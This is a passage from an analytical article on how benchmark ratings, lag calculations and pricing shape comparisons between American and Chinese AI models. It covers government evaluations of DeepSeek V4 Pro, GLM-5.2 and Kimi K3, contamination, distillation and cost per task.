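Arena uses the same formula, with a rival's rating in place of the question's difficulty. CAISI converts its results to similar units, in which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. The zero is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

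### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. V4 is an open-weight model, so CAISI could run it on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, CAISI repeated a science test for which DeepSeek had already reported a score, and got the same result, 90%.

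The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
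| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
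| All five | Rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Two of the nine benchmarks are held out, meaning their questions aren't public. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI-2 set, which a few outside organizations may have seen.

GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). The margin on each rating is 28 points, which puts the true factor between roughly 11 and 18 if the errors are independent. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and about 60% of the time if V4 solves it 10% of the time.

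The factor of 14 is hard to see in the table. On PortBench, where the difference looks dramatic, scores of 78% and 44% differ by a factor of only 4.5 in odds. This is because averaging over easy and hard questions always makes the gap look smaller than it is on any single question. Suppose V4 solves 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 5% in the hard half. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve 99% of the easy tasks and 43% of the hard ones. It would score 71% overall against V4's 47.5%, a difference of less than a factor of three in odds.

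There is hardly any gap on the mathematics tests. V4 scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three and higher than Opus 4.6 on each. These tests are close to saturated, so the best models solve nearly everything and have little room to pull ahead. The tests are also short. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so each one is worth 1.7 points. An analyst who looked only at mathematics would call the two countries level, but the gap on PortBench is 34 points.

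### How much the weights matter

CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. This is a natural choice, but it makes some benchmarks count much more than others. ARC-AGI-2 counts for a fifth of the total because it is the only test of abstract reasoning, while each of the three mathematics tests counts for a fifteenth.

Plain averages, which are much cruder than CAISI's method, show the size of the effect. GPT-5.5 averages 83% and V4 averages 63% when the tests are weighted by domain, compared with 87% and 72% when all nine tests count equally.

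Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models, argue that V4's huge deficit comes from three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond (a hacking test), PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The scores support this, since those three tests have half the total weight, and on the other six GPT-5.5 averages 92% and V4 88%. Brand and Lambert add that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and used IRT to extrapolate the rest, and that its scoring of ARC-AGI-2 differs from the public leaderboard's.

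This doesn't mean the three tests are unfair. A test on which both models get almost everything right reveals little about which is stronger, so any useful measure of the gap will depend heavily on the tests that still separate them. But the size of the gap then depends on a few decisions about which hard tests to include, and the published margin of 28 points doesn't cover the uncertainty from those decisions.

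### Three to six months, or eight

In its technical report, DeepSeek found that V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on standard reasoning tests, and concluded that the model trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI judged V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The company's estimate is, oddly, less flattering than the two-month lag that CAISI read into the company's own scores.

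In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, who favors tighter export controls, called DeepSeek's range broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven months. That seems fair for the upper end of the range, but the difference between three months and eight is large when American developers release new models every few weeks.

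One objection to CAISI's number is that an American agency ran the tests and outsiders can't check all of them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on AI chips and so has a stake in whether China appears to be catching up. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and as of May CAISI had published only a short description of it and promised more.

CAISI replies that it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. This rules out the simplest kind of bias, where an evaluator runs twenty tests and publishes the nine that suit it. But the list could still have favored American strengths from the start, and fixing it in advance doesn't help anyone verify a score.

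Publishing PortBench would let others verify CAISI's results, but developers could then train on it, which would ruin it as a test. V4's poor results on two other tests are better evidence for CAISI's findings, because the hacking puzzles are public and a private foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the puzzles and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2, about the same gap as on PortBench.

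### GLM-5.2

In July, CAISI published a second assessment, of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released on June 16. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI probably would not have published those figures if it were determined to exaggerate the American lead.

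GLM-5.2's scores have the same pattern as V4's. The model got 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on the three mathematics tests, and it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (95.0%) on SMT 2025. On PortBench it got 41.7%, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on PortBench, and CAISI measured GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6.

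CAISI had found something similar the previous year with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In its tests, the model beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

The individual scores give only weak support for concluding from the two 2026 assessments that the best Chinese model moved up from the level of GPT-5 to that of GPT-5.2 in under two months. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4 eight of the same tests, and their scores were within about two points of each other on seven. On the eighth, the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher.

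The set of tests had also changed. GLM-5.2's results include ExploitBench, a new hacking benchmark that V4 wasn't tested on, and leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done poorly. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change of tests. CAISI promises to choose its tests in advance for each report, but not to keep them the same across reports, so the ratings in one report aren't necessarily comparable with those in the next.

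Newer models have since replaced both. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% on a public coding benchmark, just above the 74.0% of Anthropic's Opus 5. In October, a later Moonshot model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Results like DeepSeek's have shrunk before under private testing. The Moonshot result deserves more trust because someone other than the developer ran the tests.

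### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. This can easily happen by accident because much training text comes from the internet, where benchmarks are also posted. A contaminated model may have memorized answers it couldn't have worked out. Contamination also distorts any price index that uses benchmark scores to hold quality constant.

Stanford HAI notes that the US company Meta also faced criticism in 2025 for allegedly training its Llama 4 model on test data and for using special variants to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

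V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, and 44% on PortBench, whose questions are private. GPT-5.5 dropped only from 81% to 78%, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped from 73% to 41%, almost exactly like V4. Unless GPT-5.4 mini had also memorized the public test, the simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and weaker models lose more points on it. Contamination could have inflated both models' public scores, but the drops alone don't prove it, and they certainly don't prove that contamination is worse in Chinese developers' models.

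Benchmarks can have faulty questions as well as leaked ones. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates as high as 42%, the figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The label on its chart is "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the rate across all of GSM8K is probably much lower.

### Prompts, token budgets and software

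For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt written by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a statement of confidence. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 differed by less than two points on each of those tests, so the prompt affected scores several times more than the choice between the two models did.

The coding and hacking tests have longer tasks, so models work as agents and keep trying until they finish or use up a set budget. CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens, counting each token the model writes at 100%, each new token it reads at 23%, and every token that passes through it, including repeats, at 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens, read 400,000 new ones and passed 10 million through in total would use 492,000 weighted tokens, nearly all of the 500,000 allowed on SWE-Bench Verified. A common budget stops a developer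 from raising its score through endless attempts, but it penalizes a wordy model even if its tokens are cheap.

V4 may have lost points this way. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for it on SWE-Bench Verified, while CAISI measured 74%. Their scores for Opus 4.6 were much closer, at 80.8% and 79%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests the prompt, the agent software and the token budget as likely causes. Because V4's score has a margin of nearly three points, this is only a hint that the setup hurt V4 more than Opus.

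Brand and Lambert think CAISI's approach understates what models can do because it runs every model in the same basic agent program, while developers train their models to work in richer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. As evidence, they cite the port of Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one programming language to another. The port involved a million lines of changes, well beyond what tests like PortBench would suggest is possible.

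It isn't clear whether better software would help the United States or China more, and Brand and Lambert disagree about this. Brand thinks open-weight models are close to the best closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead. They agree that Epoch AI's index, another IRT scale, has shown a smaller gap than CAISI's.

CAISI also turned off some of the American models' safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked many hacking requests. That is reasonable for measuring frontier capability, but ordinary customers can't get the same results. Safeguards matter less for an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

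### Chinese-language work

None of CAISI's nine benchmarks tests how well a model works in Chinese, and language can change the result a lot. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores on two sets of short factual questions. On the English set, V4 scored 57.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, a gap of nearly 18 points. On the Chinese set, V4 scored 84.4% and Gemini scored 85.9%, a gap of less than two points.

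DeepSeek also compared the two models on everyday Chinese writing tasks. V4 won 62.7% of the comparisons and Gemini won 34.1%. That would be a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale, nearly three times the American lead on Arena. In another comparison, human judges who didn't know which model was which rated V4 at least as good as Opus 4.6 on 63% of the Chinese office tasks tested.

These tests deserve the same suspicion as PortBench, because DeepSeek designed them around its own customers' requests and outsiders can't check them. There were also only 30 office tasks. Still, DeepSeek did report that Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4 by 52.0% to 45.9% on the hardest creative writing prompts. For a Chinese company choosing a model to write reports in Chinese, a comparison like this is probably more useful than CAISI's rating.

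### Order and distance

Benchmark scores can rank two models correctly and still give a wrong idea of the distance between them. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 got 96% and V4 got 90%. On PortBench, they got 78% and 44%. The gap is six points on the first test and 34 on the second, but on both, V4 failed about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.5. Whether V4 is equally far behind on the two tests depends on whether one compares successes or failures. The ratio of failures may be more useful to a company that pays someone to fix each failure.

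IRT measures the distance in a third way, using odds. A given number of points always means the same ratio of odds, but only if each model has a single ability that applies to every question, and real models don't. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified by 87% to 81% but lost on PortBench by 61% to 78%, though both test software engineering. No single ability can reproduce both results, so the fitted rating is a compromise, and adding or dropping one test can move it.

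This makes the order less reliable for models that are close together, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When the gap is large, the order is usually reliable. GPT-5.5 scored at least as high as V4 on all nine tests, so no choice of weights could put V4 ahead. But the average gap between them ranges from four to 20 points, depending on which tests are counted and how much weight each gets.

A model's rating can rest on very little evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, based Kimi K3's cyber rating on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The agencies therefore gave the model a wider margin of error than the others. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in that report and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so results on the benchmark also vary somewhat.

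ExploitBench gives partial credit for each step toward taking over a piece of software. K3 earned a little over half as much credit as Mythos Preview (32% versus 57%), but it never reached the last and most valuable step, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target. The most capable models reached that step on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

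## How many months one country is behind another

Capability lag is the time between one country's models reaching a level and the other country's models reaching it. It has become the usual way to describe the American lead, probably because a gap of eight months is easier to understand than a gap of 460 rating points. But the same test scores can give very different numbers of months, depending on how one counts.

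### Three calculations

Many published lags come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses IRT to combine results from many benchmarks. CAISI estimates a difficulty for each question. Epoch AI estimates one for each whole benchmark instead, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) explains, and adds a slope, α, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. With θ and δ meaning the same as in CAISI's formula, a model's predicted score is

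score = σ(α(θ − δ))

Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores can move by a point or two as new results come in.

The same article works out Kimi K3's lag in three ways. K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and its preliminary ECI score put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. (Epoch AI's later and fuller score, 157.3, left it between the same two.)

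The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the time since the leader passed the follower's level. The American frontier passed K3's level on March 5, which was 133 days, or 4.4 months, before K3 appeared. A second method compares K3 with the nearest American model on each side. K3 was better than the February model and worse than the March one, so the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. A third method fits a trend line through each country's leading models and measures how many months apart the lines are, which gives 6.1. Trend lines smooth over chance differences in release dates, but the result depends on the type of curve, and they also smooth over real breakthroughs.

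| Calculation | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the leader passed K3's level | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Nearest American models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

The choice of index matters more here than the choice of calculation. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 did well on.

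All three calculations measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can be much longer. On the article's trend lines, Chinese models take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The estimated lag can also change by months depending on how close two scores must be to count as a match. SemiAnalysis treats DeepSeek V3 as having matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release, though V3 scored 94.1 on its composite and GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150. If GPT-5, released in August 2025, counts as ahead of V4, the lag is 8.5 months, close to the eight months that CAISI found. If scores within one point count as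 a tie, the first American model ahead of V4 was GPT-5 Pro in October, and the lag is 6.5 months. The 90% interval around V4's score is almost four points wide, which is too wide to tell which estimate is better.

The date of measurement also matters, because a lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3, the date for which *Prediction* (Dborin) had forecast an open model at the frontier, it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. Customers had been able to use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service since October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting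 to that date would give a lag of only 52 days.

### Seven months on average

Epoch AI avoided having to pick a single day by averaging China's lag behind the United States over many days. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it took the best Chinese model's ECI score and counted the days since the leading American model had last scored at that level or below, treating scores within one point as equal. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

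A lag that stays at seven months doesn't mean that the gap in capability stays the same. The gap in index points is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress:

gap in points = lag in years × frontier's gain in points per year

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models had gained about six points a year. At these rates, a country that stayed seven months behind would have seen its gap in capability grow from 3.5 points to over eight.

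It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. If the frontier sped up again, to 28 points a year, and a follower stayed eight points behind, its lag would fall from about seven months to under three and a half, and the follower would seem to be catching up fast.

Months are more useful to someone preparing for a capability to spread, such as a bank that must fix its software before anyone can download a model able to break into it. Points are better for comparing what the two countries can do on the same day.

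### Does eight points equal four months?

Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight ECI points. It likened the eight points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models on August 7, 2025 and April 23, 2026, a gap of eight and a half months, more than twice the four-month lag.

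The example explains a little of the mismatch. Seven weeks before GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro had already come within half a point of its score, so the frontier took about seven months to gain the eight points, which is consistent with the trend of 14 points a year.

Most of the remaining mismatch between the four-month lag and the eight-point gap comes from Epoch AI's rule for catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times, re-estimated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model that is probably slightly worse can therefore still count as level. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. The eight-point gap is a plain difference between scores, with no such allowance, so it fits the six-month lag fairly well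 and the four-month lag less well.

In an earlier version, from October 2025, Epoch AI put the open-weight gap at three months and seven points, and compared it to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Those models were released a little under four months apart, so converting seven points to three months roughly worked. But later versions of the index put o3 and GPT-5 only three points apart, so the comparison no longer holds.

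### The national gap and the open-weight gap

China's lag behind the United States is different from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, though people often treat them as the same. Epoch AI's averages for almost the same period, from 2023 to late 2025, were seven months for the national lag and three months for the open-weight lag. The two are related because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed.

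Meta's models probably account for a large part of the difference. For much of that time the best open-weight models were American. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 129 on the index, while the best Chinese model scored about 125. A more lenient rule for ties may account for some of the rest.

The two gaps can also move separately. If an American company published the weights of a model as good as its closed rivals, the open-weight gap would close without any change in China. That isn't close to happening, because Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3 by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the open-weight gap would grow, but China would be no further behind. Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service, so they count only toward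 the national gap.

Headlines can add to the confusion. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, about a report by Mozilla, compares Chinese open-weight models with American frontier models, which leaves out closed Chinese models and open American ones. This comparison is reasonable, but it measures a third quantity.

The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI gives this pattern as one reason its own four-month estimate may be too low, since open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily for public tests.

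Governments have looked most closely at hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Clark explains the range in *Import AI 465*. On 70 narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On a long simulated attack that required chaining many steps together, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

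In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI that measures hacking ability. It placed the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model, released in October, had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

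All the open-weight models in these hacking results are Chinese, so the open-weight gap here is close to the gap between the two countries. These figures measure only hacking, while the national average of seven months covers everything in Epoch AI's index.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how widely estimates of one model's lag can differ. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of them; GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier, on 19; and Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, on 12. Taken at face value, these results could suggest that China was only weeks behind. The Artificial Analysis index, which ranked K3 third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also gave a lag of five to seven weeks.

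Moonshot was more careful in its announcement, which Clark quotes, saying that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" and naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), however, Chris McGuire says that the company claimed performance comparable to the best American models.

The choice of tests helped K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or agent work, and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

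CAISI and AISI tested K3's hacking together and found that it failed to take full control of a target on ExploitBench. They also ran it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times. McGuire takes the joint assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in hacking.

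K3 was therefore five weeks behind on everyday agent and coding work, four or five months behind on a broad index, about six months behind in hacking, and more than seven months behind in hard mathematics. The broad index gives the fairest single estimate of the gap, though a bank worried about hackers should use the six-month figure.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All of these figures compare public models. Labs finish models before they release them, and sometimes never release them at all. A lag between what the labs have actually built would be

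true lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

where each delay is the time between a lab having a model of a given strength and releasing one. If American labs waited three months and Chinese labs one, a public lag of five months would really be seven.

American labs can have a model for months before launching one of similar strength. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to the company's documentation, and selected organizations got it in April. Anthropic launched Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI, on June 9, three and a half months after staff first had Mythos Preview. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that more thorough safety testing by American labs could add about a month to the real gap between the two countries.

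The delay between finishing and releasing a model in China is mostly unknown. It's probably shorter than the American delay because a company chasing the leader has less reason to hold back a finished model, but that's a guess. If the two delays were equal, they would cancel out, and the lag measured from public models would be correct even though both countries had better models than anyone could test.

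A held-back model doesn't always change the lag immediately. Mythos Preview didn't affect K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was well below Mythos Preview's level. Mythos Preview did affect the gap in points, which was already larger in April than a comparison of public models would show.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the follower's score depend partly on access to the leader's models. If Chinese labs get some of their progress from the outputs of American models, the lag measures how quickly they can follow with that access. They might need much longer to reach the same capability without it.

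Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5 to improve K3 and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Fable 5. K3 calling itself Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because Claude's answers are all over the internet and a model could pick up the name from ordinary training text.

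The timing also limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed. It had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used its answers only late in training, though it could have used older Claude models for longer. McGuire, who wants to restrict Chinese access to American computing power, says distillation replaces only part of training. Labs have to do the rest with their own chips and researchers.

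The Decoder argues that distillation from Claude could explain K3's poor hacking results. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. A model trained on that data would do well on general tests and badly on hacking, as K3 did. CAISI and AISI had turned off such safeguards on the American models, so they measured skills that would have been hard to copy through distillation.

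But a lab that cared more about coding and agent work than about hacking would produce the same pattern. K3.1 Pro is harder to explain by distillation. Three months after K3, it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, although hacking was the most closely guarded skill of American models. Some of its hacking ability could still come from distilled coding ability, since hacking depends heavily on coding.

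Distillation is an ordinary technique. McGuire notes that the leading American labs all distill their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid rivals from doing the same with those models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the Chinese practice "IP theft" in late July.

The evidence suggests that distillation is one of several reasons Chinese models have stayed close, rather than the main one. Following is easier than leading even without copying outputs, because the leader has already shown which capabilities are possible. Labs can also train toward well-known public benchmarks. K3 was nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4, so Moonshot had clearly done a lot of its own training. If the White House is right about the restricted chips, they also contributed to K3's score.

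No public estimate shows how much of the lag depends on distillation. Distillation should help least in hacking, where K3 was about six months behind, compared with four or five on the ECI. But the two figures come from different tests, and their margins of error are larger than the one- or two-month difference between them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

American efforts to stop distillation could eventually provide a better test. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation as reasons that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. But if the lag does grow that much, it will be hard to tell which of the three caused it.

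## What it costs to get the same result from rival models

A country whose best model is five months behind could still be ahead in much everyday work if its models do that work for a tenth of the price. Most claims about such price gaps rest on list prices, the posted prices per million tokens before discounts. On August 1, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that output priced at $25 on Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 28 cents on DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model, "a 99% discount". Two weeks later, DeepSeek raised that price to $1.32 during peak hours.

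List prices are per token, but customers care more about the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens the model needs and how often it fails. The provider's own cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and everything else needed to produce the tokens. The provider can charge far more than that or, for a while, less.

### Fresh input, cached input and output

Providers usually post separate prices for fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text the model processes for the first time. Cached input is text it has processed recently, and providers charge much less for it because they can reuse stored results. Output is the text the model generates, including the reasoning many models produce before answering, and it costs the most.

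Cached input matters most for agents, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. One that takes 40 steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens reads two million tokens, nearly all of them repeats. The price of a completed task is then

(F × p_F + C × p_C + O × p_O) / s

where F, C and O are the millions of fresh, cached and output tokens in one attempt, each p is the matching price, and s is the share of attempts that succeed.

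In its May evaluation, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini. V4's prices were $1.74 for fresh input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output, and GPT-5.4 mini's were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. Analysts often blend such prices by assuming three input tokens, all fresh, for every output token. This gives $2.18 for V4 and $1.69 for GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 looks 29% more expensive.

An agent's job might instead use two million cached tokens, 100,000 fresh ones and 50,000 of output. If one attempt is enough, V4 costs 2 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 1.74 + 0.05 × 3.48, or about $0.38, and GPT-5.4 mini costs about $0.45. V4 is 16% cheaper for this job, mostly because its cached tokens cost a fifth as much. GPT-5.4 mini would be cheaper for a job like summarizing a long document once.

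The result also depends heavily on the date. Three days is a long time for some of these prices. Parameter (2026) reports that DeepSeek cut its cached price by 90%, and it did so within a week of launching V4 on April 24. It also began a temporary 75% discount on V4 Pro. In May it made that discount permanent, and in August it replaced the discounted prices with peak and off-peak rates, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists. The same job costs:

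| Price list | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro at launch | $1.74 | $0.145 | $3.48 | $0.64 |
| V4 Pro, prices CAISI used | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $0.38 |
| V4 Pro with the 75% discount | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.09 |
| V4 Pro from August 16, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.42 |
| V4 Pro from August 16, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.21 |
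| GPT-5.4 mini, prices CAISI used | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.45 |

DeepSeek's peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. on weekdays in Beijing. American office hours fall outside them, so an office in New York pays half as much as one in Shanghai for the same work.

Because V4 is open-weight, other companies also sell access to it at their own prices. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026) reports 47 price changes in 91 days for the April version on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The input price fell from $1.28 to $0.53 between November 25 and 28, then rose to $0.89 the next day.

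### CAISI's cost comparisons

To choose an American model for comparison, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left, and its capability rating was close to V4's. The first filter makes sense, but the second is questionable because price per token is a poor guide to price per task. A model with a higher price per token might have been cheaper on the tasks if it needed a third as many tokens, but CAISI would have excluded it before counting them.

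CAISI then averaged each model's cost over the tasks that both models solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method can't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. V4's costs are partly hypothetical, because they apply DeepSeek's posted prices to CAISI's own runs of the model.

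Counting only shared successes ensures that both models produced the same result, but it leaves out money spent on failures. This omission makes little difference here, since the two models' success rates were within seven points of each other on all seven tests. It could make a big difference when comparing models of unequal ability.

CAISI used the undiscounted prices even though the 75% discount was already running. That was defensible, because the discount was due to end on May 5. The discount cut all three prices by the same proportion, so at the discounted prices V4 would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks, by 65% to 88%.

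CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. The two evaluations used different models and tests, so they don't show exactly how much DeepSeek's relative cost fell in seven months. The cut in the cached price probably helped, since at the launch price the example job would have cost more on V4 than on GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 did not compare costs.

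### Is Kimi K3 cheap?

On the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) wrote that the model might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost". List prices supported the claim about cost. K3 charged $3 per million fresh input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol charged $5 and $30. Kylon's *The Real Cost of Kimi K3*, a software vendor's blog post, put both K3 prices 70% below Claude Fable 5's.

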